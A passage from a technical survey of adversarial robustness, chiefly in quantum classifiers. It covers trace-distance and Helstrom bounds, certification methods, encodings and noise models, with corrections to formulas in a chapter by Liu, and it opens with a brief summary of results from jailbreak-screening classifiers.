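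Screening requests and answers with a separate classifier avoids the damage to other abilities, because it leaves the model unchanged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such a system to stop people from obtaining dangerous information. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. An earlier version had resisted attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a successor that uses less computation.

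These low rates are averages over all users, most of whom ask about nothing close to the forbidden subjects. The rates could be much higher for chemists or biologists. Similarly, in the Gaussian model with unequal classes, shifting the threshold hardly changed overall accuracy but greatly changed the results for the rare class.

Models that accept pictures as well as text can be attacked through small changes to the picture. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues built such a model on their robust version of CLIP, then trained it further to answer correctly about attacked pictures. They report improvements over earlier defences of about 30 points in describing attacked pictures and about 20 points in answering questions about them, with little or no loss on clean pictures. When they applied the second stage of training to a model built on ordinary CLIP instead, training collapsed.

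## How measurement limits a quantum classifier

A quantum classifier learns about its input only by measuring a quantum state, whereas a classical classifier can read every feature of its input exactly. No measurement can reliably tell two similar states apart, which limits accuracy when inputs from different classes have similar states. The same limit gives some protection against adversaries, because a slight change to the state can't change the measurement results by much.

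### States, circuits and encodings

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a vector of length 1 with two components, called amplitudes. A measurement returns 0 or 1 with probabilities equal to the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes, so a qubit with amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0 in 64% of cases and 1 in 36%. Measuring usually destroys the original state, so estimating these probabilities takes many copies of it. A system of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes.

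A pure state is one that a single vector describes completely. Noise produces mixed states, which are random mixtures of pure ones. A density matrix, written ρ or σ, describes either kind. For a pure state, it is the product of the vector with its conjugate transpose, and for a mixed state, it is the average of such products. The probability of a measurement outcome is Tr(Πρ), where the matrix Π represents the outcome and has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

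A quantum classifier applies a circuit, a sequence of operations called gates, to an input state and then measures the result. Training adjusts the gates. A circuit followed by a measurement is itself a measurement of the input state, so any limit that holds for all measurements also holds for every quantum classifier, however well trained.

A quantum classifier must first encode classical data in a quantum state. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (Pira and Rebentrost, 2026) describes the common encodings. Angle encoding uses each feature as the angle by which a gate rotates a qubit. Amplitude encoding scales the list of features to length 1 and uses the results as the state's amplitudes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so it needs 3,072 qubits under angle encoding with one qubit per feature. Amplitude encoding needs only 12, because 12 qubits have 2¹² = 4,096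 amplitudes.

### Trace distance and Helstrom's limit

The trace distance T between two states ρ and σ is half the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of ρ − σ. It is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that some measurement can always tell apart.

The trace distance T between two states ρ and σ limits how much the probability of a measurement outcome can differ between them. Both density matrices have trace 1, so the eigenvalues of ρ − σ add up to zero, with the positive ones adding up to T and the negative ones to −T. The difference in the probability of an outcome, Tr(Πρ) − Tr(Πσ), is a sum of these eigenvalues, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the positive eigenvalues are multiplied by 1 and the negative ones by 0, which gives T. An adversary who moves a state by a trace distance of at most ε therefore changes no outcome probability by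 more than ε.

The same fact limits how well anyone can identify a state. Suppose that a source prepares ρ or σ with equal probability, and an observer guesses ρ if a certain outcome occurs and σ otherwise. The guess is correct with probability

½ Tr(Πρ) + ½ (1 − Tr(Πσ)) = ½ + ½ [Tr(Πρ) − Tr(Πσ)] ≤ (1 + T)/2.

Helstrom's limit is the highest possible probability of correctly identifying which of two quantum states was given, and the measurement that reaches it is the Helstrom measurement. For two equally likely states at a trace distance T of 0.2, for example, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time. For pure states, T = √(1 − F), where the overlap F is the squared magnitude of the inner product of the two state vectors.

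### One measurement per input

A single-shot classifier takes its label from one measurement. Its accuracy is the average probability of the correct outcome, so an adversary who can change each input state by at most ε in trace distance can lower the accuracy by at most ε. If ε is 0.05, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy keeps at least 90%. The accuracy of ordinary image networks with similar clean accuracy falls to about zero under the usual attacks.

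Helstrom's limit also applies to clean accuracy. With two equally common classes, a single-shot classifier has to distinguish between the two classes' average states. Its clean accuracy is at most (1 + T)/2, where T is the trace distance between those states.

This leaves little room for a trade-off. With probability ε, an adversary can replace the state with that of a random input from the other class, which moves the density matrix by at most ε. A classifier with clean accuracy A is right with probability A when the original state remains, and with probability 1 − A after a replacement. For two equally common classes, therefore,

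A − ε ≤ robust accuracy ≤ (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A).

With A = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, robust accuracy lies between 90% and 90.5%. If 95% is the best clean accuracy any single-shot classifier can reach, then a classifier that reaches it also has robust accuracy within half a percentage point of the best possible.

Liu gives a more precise bound on how much noise can change accuracy. Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the average states of two equally common classes, and Σ̃₊ and Σ̃₋ the averages after the noise. The change in single-shot accuracy is at most the trace distance between the mixtures ½(Σ̃₊ + Σ₋) and ½(Σ₊ + Σ̃₋), and the Helstrom measurement for these two mixtures attains this bound. If the noise adds the same matrix to both averages, the mixtures are identical and accuracy stays the same, even if the noise changes every state substantially.

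### The most probable outcome

A many-shot classifier measures many copies of the state and predicts the most frequent outcome. With enough copies, this is the most probable outcome. Suppose there are two classes and the predicted one has probability p. A perturbation that moves the state by a trace distance of less than p − ½ can't bring that probability down to one half, so the prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct. With more than two classes, the prediction stays the same if the trace distance is less than half the difference between the two highest probabilities.

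The bound p − ½ does not use the fact that the classifier gave probability p to the original state. Weber, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this fact to derive an optimal condition in *Optimal provable robustness of quantum classification via quantum hypothesis testing*. They treat the classifier as a statistical test that decides whether a state is the original, σ, or the perturbed version, ρ. The test accepts σ if the classifier gives its original answer, so it wrongly rejects σ with probability 1 − p. When the state is ρ, the probability that the test wrongly accepts σ is the probability that the classifier still gives its original answer.

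Quantum theory gives the lowest possible probability of wrongly accepting σ, for any test that wrongly rejects it with probability at most 1 − p. If even this minimum is above one half, every such classifier still prefers its original answer on ρ, and the prediction can't change. If the minimum is one half or less, the optimal test is itself a classifier that gives σ its original label with probability p but no longer prefers that label on ρ. No weaker condition could therefore guarantee the same prediction from p alone. For two pure states, the condition is

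F > ½ + √(p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9, the overlap must exceed 0.8, which means a trace distance below 0.447. The simple bound gives 0.4.

A single qubit shows where the two numbers come from. Its pure states form the surface of a sphere of radius 1, its mixed states fill the interior, and the trace distance between two states is half the straight-line distance between them. A two-outcome measurement can divide the sphere in half with a flat boundary through the centre. A pure state that gives its predicted outcome with probability 0.9 lies 0.8 above this boundary. If the adversary can use only pure states, the state must move about 53 degrees along the surface to reach the boundary, at a trace distance of 0.447 from where it started. The direct route through the interior, which requires mixed states, reaches the boundary at a trace distance of 0.4, so the simple bound is exact here if the adversary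 may use them. These results also show that Liu's much smaller limit, about 0.03 at p = 0.9, is sufficient for a stable prediction but not necessary, although Liu presents it as both.

In practice nobody knows p exactly. Weber and colleagues run the circuit N times and subtract √(ln(1/α)/(2N)) from the observed frequency to get a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α. If 930 of 1,000 runs give the same outcome and α is 0.001, the bound is 0.871. The guarantee then covers pure states within a trace distance of about 0.41 of the input.

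Knowing more about the classifier can give a larger guarantee. In *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, Guan and Ying (2026) use full knowledge of the circuit to compute the exact distance from an input state to the nearest state with a different label. Outcome probabilities are linear in the density matrix, so finding this distance is a convex optimisation problem, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for classical networks. But the density matrix of n qubits has 4ⁿ entries, so the exact method is practical only for small circuits.

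The method in *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (Guan and Huang, 2026) requires knowledge of only the classifier's final measurement. In one example, the predicted class has a probability of 34.9% and the runner-up 24.0%, and the measurement gives the predicted class at least 34% for every state. A rival class must therefore reach at least 34% to win. By the paper's formulas, this raises the guaranteed trace distance for pure states from about 0.07 to 0.12.

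### The price of more copies

Measuring more copies improves accuracy but removes the single-shot limit on the damage an attack can do. If two pure states have overlap F, then n copies of each have overlap Fⁿ. The table starts from two states at trace distance 0.2, so F = 0.96, and assumes the best joint measurement of all the copies.

| Copies | Overlap | Trace distance | Correct identification |
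|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 78.9% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

With a hundred copies, a classifier can accurately separate the two states if they belong to different classes. The same measurement responds just as reliably when one state is a perturbed version of the other, so the copies also make the classifier sensitive to small changes.

Whether this lowers robust accuracy depends on the margin p − ½. Suppose that a measurement has two outcomes and gives the correct one with probability 0.55 for every input, and that a perturbation of trace distance 0.1 lowers this probability to 0.45. The classifier measures each copy separately and takes a majority vote.

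| Measurements per input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These classifiers differ only in the number of copies they use, and each gain in clean accuracy lowers accuracy under attack by the same amount. If the probabilities were 0.9 before the attack and 0.8 after it, a majority vote over 101 measurements would raise both accuracies to nearly 100%. Averaging therefore improves both accuracies when the margin is larger than the attack budget, but raises clean accuracy and lowers accuracy under attack when the margin is smaller.

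A better circuit might increase the margins, but only up to Helstrom's limit. If the average states of two equally common classes are 0.1 apart in trace distance, no measurement of a single copy can identify the class correctly with an average probability above 0.55. Weber and colleagues suggest that this connection between distinguishing classes and resisting perturbations could help explain the trade-offs observed in classification.

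The second table assumes the adversary changes every copy in the same way. This is realistic for classical data, because the classifier prepares all its copies from the same altered features. If the adversary's budget instead limited the trace distance between the joint states of all the copies, accuracy would again fall by at most ε, however many copies the classifier used.

### How an encoding magnifies a perturbation

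With classical data, the adversary's budget usually limits the change to each feature, and the encoding determines how far the state moves. Small changes to many features can move the whole state almost as far as possible. Suppose that each of 100 features sets the angle of its own qubit, and the adversary rotates every qubit by 0.4 radians. Each qubit has an overlap of cos²(0.2), or about 0.96, with its original state. These overlaps multiply, so the overlap for all 100 qubits is cos²⁰⁰(0.2), or about 0.018. This corresponds to a trace distance of about 0.99, where the maximum is 1.

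The calculation is almost the same as for 100 copies, because each qubit provides separate evidence of the change. For small angles, the trace distance is about half the angle times √n, where n is the number of qubits. To keep the trace distance fixed as the number of features grows, the change per feature must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

The effect of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, 8/255, depends heavily on the encoding. If feature values from 0 to 1 become rotation angles from 0 to π, shifting every feature by 8/255 rotates each qubit by about 0.1 radians. With 3,072 qubits, the trace distance between the original and perturbed states is 0.9997. Under amplitude encoding, the trace distance is the sine of the angle between the original and perturbed feature vectors. For an image whose values are around 0.5, the feature vector has an l2 norm of about 28 and the perturbation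 has a norm of 1.74, so the trace distance is at most about 0.06.

Amplitude encoding seems far safer by this measure, but it can also bring the classes close together. *Limitations of Amplitude Encoding on Quantum Classification* (2025) shows that, under plausible assumptions about the data, the average encoded states of different classes are separated by only a small trace distance. No circuit can then bring the training loss much below the level of random guessing. Amplitude encoding also discards the norm of the feature vector, so multiplying every feature by the same positive number leaves the state unchanged. This protects the classifier against such rescaling but loses any information the norm carried about the label.

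How much accuracy is lost this way depends on the data. For network traffic records with four numbers each, *Where Does a Variational Quantum Classifier Lose Accuracy?* (2026) found that angle encoding allowed 3.7 points more accuracy than amplitude encoding. With sixteen numbers per record, the two encodings allowed about the same accuracy.

### Lipschitz bounds

A large trace distance shows only that some measurement could detect the change. In the example with 100 qubits, if a classifier measures one qubit and ignores the rest, its outcome probabilities change by no more than 0.2. A bound for a particular classifier must account for its circuit and measurement.

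Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2024), in *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, derive such a bound for circuits in which gate j turns the state by an angle w_j·x + θ_j. Here x is the list of features, w_j a list of weights and θ_j a constant. A fixed matrix H_j determines the kind of turn. The output f(x) is the average value of a measured quantity M. Its Lipschitz constant, or fastest rate of change, is at most

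L = 2‖M‖ Σ ‖w_j‖ ‖H_j‖,

where ‖w_j‖ is an l2 length and the norm of a matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue.

The proof follows a small change in x through the circuit. The change alters the angle of gate j by at most ‖w_j‖ times its size, and this moves the state vector by at most ‖H_j‖ times the change in angle. The other gates preserve lengths, so they do not magnify the movement. Adding the movements from all the gates gives the sum in the formula, and the average of M changes at most 2‖M‖ times as fast as the state vector. If the classifier predicts the sign of f(x), no perturbation with an l2 size below |f(x)|/L can change its prediction.

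The bound can be exact or very loose. For an ordinary rotation of one qubit, ‖H_j‖ is ½, so a circuit with 100 such rotations and weights of length 1 has L = 100 if M takes the values +1 and −1. If a single feature turns the same qubit 100 times about the same axis, the output can be cos(100x), whose rate of change reaches 100. But if 100 features each turn their own qubit once, with every qubit starting in the zero state and turning about an axis perpendicular to that state on the Bloch sphere, the true rate never exceeds 1, whatever circuit follows. The bound is loose in this case because the formula adds the effects of the gates as if they all pushed the state in the same direction.

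The weights w_j affect the bound but the constants θ_j do not. Many quantum classifiers use a fixed encoding, in which the designer chooses the weights in advance and training adjusts only the constants. Training then can't change L, although it can still change the margin |f(x)| and the true rate of change. With a trainable encoding, the training program can also adjust the weights. Berberich and colleagues add a penalty to the loss,

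λ Σ ‖w_j‖² ‖H_j‖²,

where a larger λ favours smaller weights and so a smaller L. Berberich, Fellner and Holm (2025), in *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning*, compare this to ridge regression.

If L is too small, the output can't change fast enough to follow the correct labels, and accuracy falls. In Berberich and colleagues' simulations, a moderate penalty improved clean accuracy and a large one lowered it. Suppose two inputs from different classes are a distance 2r apart, and the classifier should give them outputs of +m and −m. The output has to change by 2m over that distance, so L must be at least m/r. With a smaller L, the margins must be smaller, and the classifier needs more measurements to determine the sign of the output.

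An encoding can also have a lower limit on how far apart it places different inputs. *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning* (2026) gives an example with both limits, in which a single feature rotates one qubit by an angle between 0 and π. The trace distance between two encoded states is then at least 1/π times and at most ½ times the difference between the inputs. The upper limit restricts what an adversary can do with a small change, and the lower limit keeps different inputs distinguishable. The lower limit can't exceed the upper one, so making an encoding less sensitive everywhere eventually brings the classes closer together as well, and a classifier then needs more copies of the encoded state to tell them apart.

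## Noise and non-robust features in quantum classifiers

A classical probability distribution is a quantum state whose density matrix has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. To give classical data to a quantum classifier, one can round the features to finitely many digits and store each input x as its own basis state. A measurement then recovers x exactly, so the quantum classifier can do anything a classical one can, but no more, because any measurement of a basis state amounts to a rule, possibly randomized, that assigns a label to x. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues also covers randomized rules, so it limits every quantum classifier on these states.

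The argument takes both the data and the adversary's power from the classical setting. The adversary can change x to any x′ within the classical budget, even though two different basis states are always at trace distance 1, the maximum. The theorem therefore might not apply to small changes to quantum states.

Liu's chapter in *Quantum Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (Springer, 2026) looks for examples that do. Several formulas in the February 2026 version contain errors, which the printed book may have corrected, so this section rederives the results.

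### The classical example rebuilt from qubits

Liu defines a quantum feature as Tr(Λσ), the average value of a measured quantity Λ in the state σ. As in Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label and robust if it still does after the perturbation.

The input is a product state of d + 1 qubits. The expectation value of one strong qubit has the same sign as the label with probability p. Each of the d weak qubits is only slightly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it well. The perturbation reverses this correlation in the weak qubits and leaves the strong qubit unchanged. By the classical proof, if p > 1/2, any classifier with accuracy above p on the clean states has accuracy below p on the perturbed states.

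Liu describes the perturbation as slight, which is true of each qubit but not of the whole state. Suppose there are 10,000 weak qubits, and measuring each one gives +1 or −1 with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label. The sum of the outcomes has the wrong sign for about one input in 740, as in the classical example. Reversing the sign of that average moves each qubit by a trace distance of only 0.03. But the overlaps between the original and perturbed qubits multiply, so the state of all 10,000 moves by 0.9999. This attack lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. Any other attack with the same effect must be nearly as large, because the accuracy of a single-shot classifier can't fall by more than the trace distance.

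The attack can be small if the budget applies to each copy of the state. Suppose each weak qubit leans by only 0.0003. Reversing the lean then moves one copy of the state by 0.03. A classifier that measures 10,000 copies collects a hundred million outcomes, and their average has the right sign as often as before. The attack reverses that sign just as reliably, although all the copies together have again moved by 0.9999. Liu's classifier uses exact average values, which require many copies, so the example does show a trade-off under small perturbations, but only if the budget is per copy.

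A trace-distance budget also limits how useful a non-robust feature can be on a single copy of the quantum state. If the values of Λ lie between −1 and +1, a perturbation of trace distance ε changes the feature by at most 2ε. With a budget of 0.05, any feature whose average product with the label exceeds 0.1 stays useful under the worst attack, so a non-robust feature can have an average product of at most 0.1.

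Liu gives a second, longer version of the example that does not faithfully reproduce the classical one. In this version, the label depends only on whether the first qubit lies in the upper half of the sphere of qubit states. The classifier that reads this qubit makes errors because its threshold is deliberately off-centre. If the threshold were centred, the classifier would label every input correctly, and the perturbation would not affect it because the perturbation does not change the first qubit. The trade-off is therefore between two particular classifiers, and the one with the centred threshold avoids it.

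### Accuracy and prediction stability

Liu's central formula relates clean accuracy A, prediction stability S and accuracy under noise. With two classes, an answer is right after the perturbation in two cases: it was right and has not changed, or it was wrong and has changed. If errors and changes are independent, the probabilities multiply, so

accuracy under noise = AS + (1 − A)(1 − S).

For A = 0.9 and S = 0.6, this gives 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%.

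Liu assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier predicts them equally often. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that a perturbation is equally likely to change correct and incorrect answers, which does not follow from those two conditions. An adversary deliberately violates this assumption. If a classifier is 90% accurate, a perturbation that changes 40% of its answers could change only correct ones, which would leave 50% accuracy instead of 58%. It could also correct every error and spoil only 30% of the answers, which would leave 70%. Ordinary noise may well leave accuracy above 58%, because inputs near the decision boundary are more likely both to be misclassified and to have their answers changed.

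The independence assumption also affects what the formula implies about trade-offs. When S is fixed below one half, more accurate classifiers have lower accuracy under noise according to the formula. Against an adversary who changes only correct answers, accuracy is A + S − 1, which rises with A for any fixed S.

Liu also concludes that there is no trade-off when S is above one half. That holds for two classifiers with the same stability, but Liu's definition of a trade-off compares any two models. By the formula, a classifier with A = 0.95 and S = 0.6 has 59% accuracy under noise, while one with A = 0.8 and S = 0.9 has 74%, so the more accurate classifier can do worse under noise even when both have S above one half. Comparing classifiers at equal stability also leaves out the pattern in the classical examples, where the more accurate classifier was usually the less stable one.

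The chapter states the formula for any number of classes K, but it fails for three. Suppose that a classifier guesses at random among three classes, and guesses afresh after the perturbation. Then A and S are both 1/3, and accuracy under noise is obviously 1/3 as well. The formula gives 5/9. The mistake is to count every wrong answer that changes as a correction, when with three classes it may change to another wrong answer. If it is equally likely to become any of the other classes, the right formula is

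accuracy under noise = AS + (1 − A)(1 − S)/(K − 1),

which gives 1/3. At a fixed stability, the more accurate classifier is now worse only if S is below 1/K. With ten classes, the noise would have to change more than 90% of the answers.

Another formula, for classifiers that favour one class, contains the same mistake and also a sign error. For an unbiased two-class classifier that is 90% accurate and unaffected by noise, it gives an accuracy of −70%.

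### Noise just before the measurement

Independence does hold for some physical noise. Suppose that a single-shot classifier has two outcomes and that noise flips the outcome with probability q, whatever the input. Then S = 1 − q, and the two-class formula becomes

accuracy under noise = (1 − 2q)A + q.

Physicists often describe noise on a qubit using three kinds of error. An X error swaps the outcomes 0 and 1, a Z error changes only the relative sign of the two amplitudes (the phase), and a Y error does both. If these errors occur between the circuit and an ordinary measurement, q is the probability of an X or Y error, and Z errors have no effect. In *Robust data encodings for quantum classifiers*, LaRose and Coyle (2020) derive the same rule, in which noise changes the probability of outcome 0 from x to (1 − 2q)x + q.

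Liu's version ends in 3q/2 instead of q, which can't be right. If a classifier guesses by tossing a fair coin, flipping the result leaves its accuracy at ½, but Liu's version gives ½ + q/2.

Depolarization of strength p replaces the state, with probability p, by a completely random one. If the classes are equally common, an answer based on the random state is right half the time, so

accuracy under noise = (1 − p)A + p/2.

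Liu's formula is correct here. The effect is the same as flipping the outcome with probability p/2, which is never more than one half. The table applies both formulas to two classifiers.

| Noise | Clean accuracy 90% | Clean accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Z errors only | 90% | 70% |
| Depolarization, p = 0.5 | 70% | 60% |
| Flips, q = 0.2 | 74% | 62% |
| Flips, q = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Flips, q = 0.8 | 26% | 38% |

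The order of the two classifiers reverses only when q is above one half. Liu calls this a trade-off, but exchanging the names of the two outputs removes it, with no need to give up clean accuracy. If the noise flips 80% of the outcomes, only 20% are still flipped after the exchange, and the classifiers score 74% and 62%. Anyone with a few labelled examples that have passed through the noise could see that accuracy was below one half and make the exchange.

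Amplitude damping, in which a qubit decays from 1 to 0 with probability γ, flips only outcome 1. If the classes are equally common, the average accuracy becomes (1 − γ)A + γ/2, so this noise never reverses the order either, although only the class with outcome 1 loses accuracy.

Many-shot classifiers lose less accuracy to noise. The noisy probability (1 − 2q)x + q is on the same side of one half as x whenever q is below one half, so with enough copies every label stays the same. LaRose and Coyle prove this for any encoding of the data in one qubit. When q is above one half, every label reverses. In simulations with X and Y errors, *Machine learning applications for noisy intermediate-scale quantum computers* (2022) found that the number of misclassified inputs jumped sharply to its maximum at q = 1/2.

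For K classes, Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, show that depolarization changes each class probability y to

p/K + (1 − p)y.

Depolarizing noise of total strength p doesn't change which class is most probable, and its position in the circuit makes no difference. But the gaps between the class probabilities are multiplied by 1 − p, so the number of copies needed grows as 1/(1 − p)². If a circuit has 100 stages with 1% depolarization each, the total strength is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single-shot classifier for two classes then drops from 90% accuracy to 65%, while a many-shot classifier assigns the same labels but needs about 7.5 times as many copies.

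The result depends on each class having an equal share of the measurement outcomes. Suppose three classes share the four outcomes of two qubits, with two outcomes for the first class and one for each of the others. If the class probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, depolarization of strength 0.5 changes them to 0.40, 0.325 and 0.275. The predicted label then changes from the second class to the first, however many copies the classifier measures.

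Amplitude damping can also change a many-shot label. LaRose and Coyle show that an input labelled 1 keeps its label only if outcome 1 originally had a probability above 1/(2(1 − γ)), which is about 0.71 when γ = 0.3. Inputs labelled 0 always keep their label, because decay only makes outcome 0 more likely. If γ is known, lowering the threshold for label 1 from one half to (1 − γ)/2 restores all the original labels.

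Another way to protect the labels is to choose an encoding that the noise does not disturb. Every noise process leaves at least one state unchanged, so a robust encoding always exists, but it may be useless. If the noise leaves only one state unchanged, encoding every input as that state makes the predictions perfectly stable but gives the classifier no information about the input. The predictions are then as uninformative as those of the classifier that always answers "low". LaRose and Coyle describe this as a trade-off between robustness and learnability.

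### Incompatible noise

Liu calls two kinds of noise incompatible if a classifier that becomes more accurate under one becomes less accurate under the other. The chapter's example is depolarization and X errors with probability q above one half. Accuracy rises with A under depolarization but falls with A under these X errors. Liu's formula for X errors is again wrong, since it lowers the accuracy of a 90% classifier to 70% at q = 0, where there is no noise. But the formula switches from rising to falling with A at the same value of q as the correct one, so the conclusion holds.

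Exchanging the outputs helps under X errors but does harm under depolarization, so it doesn't resolve this conflict if one classifier has to handle both when the type of noise is unknown. X errors do not affect a measurement along the X axis of the qubit sphere, so a circuit can resolve the conflict by rotating the useful information onto that axis before the errors occur and measuring along it.

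Incompatible noise is more serious when it acts before the circuit, because the circuit can't then move the information out of its way. For example, suppose the average state of one class lies 0.6 along the Z axis and 0.6 along the X axis of the Bloch ball, which has radius 1, and the average state of the other class is directly opposite. A single-shot classifier is defined by a direction in this ball. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is one half plus half the component of the first class's average state in that direction. X errors with probability ½ erase the Z component, and Z errors with probability ½ erase the X component.

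| Direction of the measurement | No noise | X errors | Z errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the axes | 92.4% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Along the X axis | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Along the Z axis | 80% | 50% | 80% |

A classifier trained under X errors would learn to measure along the X axis and would do no better than chance under Z errors. Relabeling the outputs would not help, because the measurement outcome no longer depends on the class.

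The same example has a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under noise. Turning from the halfway direction to the X axis lowers accuracy by 12.4 points on clean states and raises it by 8.8 points under X errors. If the error probability is 0.2 instead, the best direction under noise lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raises accuracy under noise by 1.0. As in the Gaussian models, the trade-off occurs because the perturbation shrinks one component of the signal more than the other, which changes the best weights.

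### Perturbations that exchange states

Liu also looks for trade-offs under adversarial perturbations, where the change may depend on the input. In one example, each state of one class has a close neighbour in the other class, and the adversary swaps them. Accuracy then falls from A to 1 − A, which Liu calls a maximal trade-off.

A single-shot classifier can show the maximal trade-off, in which accuracy falls from A to 1 − A, only when A is near chance. Its accuracy falls by at most the trace-distance budget ε, so A − (1 − A) ≤ ε, and A is at most (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.05, the largest such fall is from 52.5% to 47.5%. Liu's condition on the states is also too weak to keep them within the budget. It requires an overlap of at least 1 − ε, but two pure states with an overlap of 0.95 are 0.22 apart in trace distance. To be within 0.05, they need an overlap of at least 0.9975.

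The example matters for many-shot classifiers. Given 2,000 copies, the best joint measurement has a 99.8% chance of correctly distinguishing two pure states with that overlap. An adversary who swaps the two states in every copy reduces this to 0.2%. As Liu points out, these perturbations change the true label, so the fall in accuracy counts as a failure under the corrupted-instance definition but not under the error-region definition.

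A second example is meant to show that a trade-off can also arise when no correct label changes. Each state has a feature whose sign agrees with the label with probability f, where f is more than one half. The adversary exchanges states that agree with states that disagree, always within the same class. Liu claims that accuracy after this exchange is at most

f(1 − A)/(1 − f).

A two-qubit classifier disproves the bound, which would put its accuracy at zero. The first qubit stores the label and the second stores the feature. The classifier reads the first qubit, so it is right on every input. It remains right under attack because the adversary replaces each state with another of the same class.

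The correct result follows from two numbers. Let u be the classifier's accuracy on states where the feature agrees with the label, and v its accuracy where it disagrees. Clean accuracy is fu + (1 − f)v. The exchange swaps u and v, so accuracy falls by

(2f − 1)(u − v).

With f = 0.95, a classifier that reads only the feature has u = 1 and v = 0, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. A classifier with u = v = 0.8 stays at 80%. Choosing between these two classifiers means trading accuracy against robustness, even though no correct label has changed. The trade-off is not inevitable, because the classifier that reads the first qubit avoids it.

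Liu's bound does hold if the adversary instead keeps the sign of the feature and replaces the state with one from the other class. This is the attack in the classical theorem, with the feature in the role of x₁, and the same proof works. But each state in Liu's setting has one correct label, so this replacement changes the label. The example therefore does not establish a bound for perturbations that preserve the label.

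Liu conjectured that if a useful feature is non-robust, high clean accuracy puts an upper limit on accuracy under the perturbation. The two-qubit classifier has a useful, non-robust feature, yet reading the other qubit gives 100% accuracy with or without the perturbation. The conjecture therefore needs a further condition, either that the classifier relies on the non-robust feature or that the robust features are not enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on photographs left the same question open.

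A third example uses a linear loss, which falls as the average output for each class moves toward the correct side. Liu concludes that minimising this loss on four single-qubit states maximises it on their perturbed versions, but the listed states do not support this. Before the perturbation, the average probability of outcome 0 is 1/2 for the positive class and 7/12 for the negative class. Afterwards, it is 1/8 and 49/60. The positive class has the lower probability both times, so the same measurement minimises both losses. With that measurement, the perturbation raises single-shot accuracy from 54% to 85%.

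No fixed noise process could do this, because applying the noise and then measuring is itself a measurement of the original states, and the best such measurement is right only 54% of the time. The perturbation in the example therefore has to depend on the input.

One of Liu's arguments about the linear loss still holds. Suppose a classifier gives the positive outcome with probability 0.9 for some positive state, and a perturbation brings a negative state to within a trace distance of 0.1 of that state, though its true label is still negative. The classifier must then give the perturbed state the positive outcome with probability at least 0.8, so it misclassifies it. The perturbation can be large, so this is not always an adversarial example.

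Another classifier can label both states correctly, but only with small margins. The probabilities it assigns to the two classes can differ by at most 0.1, for instance 0.55 and 0.45. With those probabilities, it is right 55% of the time with one measurement and needs about a thousand measurements per input to be nearly always right. Labeling both states correctly therefore lowers single-measurement accuracy on the original state. A classical network has no such limit, because training determines how quickly its scores change with the input.

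### Accuracy on a second distribution

Liu connects these results with the no-free-lunch theorem. Under the usual form of the theorem, no learning algorithm beats another on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible labelings. Liu uses a looser version, in which every classifier that does well on one distribution does badly on another, and asks how to find that other distribution.

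The proposal is to treat the perturbed inputs, with their original labels, as a second distribution. By definition, accuracy under noise on the first distribution is then ordinary accuracy on the second. This is a convenient way to describe a change of conditions between training and use. If the perturbation changes every answer of a two-class classifier, an accuracy of A on the first distribution becomes 1 − A on the second.

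But stability depends on the classifier as well as the perturbation. A perturbation that reverses every answer of one classifier may change none of another's, and it can never affect a classifier that always gives the same answer. One classifier may therefore do badly on the second distribution while another does well. Exchanging the states of the two classes, as in Liu's first adversarial example, changes each classifier's accuracy from A to 1 − A, so every good classifier does badly on the second distribution, but this exchange also changes the correct labels. If a perturbation preserves the correct labels and some classifier can always identify them, as in the two-qubit example, that classifier is right on both distributions.

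## High dimension and inputs close to an error

Most of the trade-offs described so far come from particular features, or from noise that damages one kind of information more than another. A more general argument is based on the distance from a typical input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, without reference to features. In a space with many dimensions, this distance can be very small even if errors are rare, which limits the robustness of both classical and quantum classifiers.

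### Concentration of measure

The squares of the coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. With n = 500, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.045, and about 98% of points have a first coordinate below 0.09. So 98% of the sphere lies within about 0.09 of the half where the first coordinate is negative, although opposite points are 2 apart. In high dimensions, any region that covers half the sphere has nearly all the rest close to it, a property called concentration of measure.

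In high dimensions, much smaller regions are also close to most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface around the north pole is 1.27 away from a point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface comes within about 0.10 of the equator, and almost all points lie near the equator. Among all regions with a given share of the surface, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point.

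Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, apply this to classifiers. If a classifier gets a share m of the sphere wrong, the average l2 distance to the nearest error is at most about

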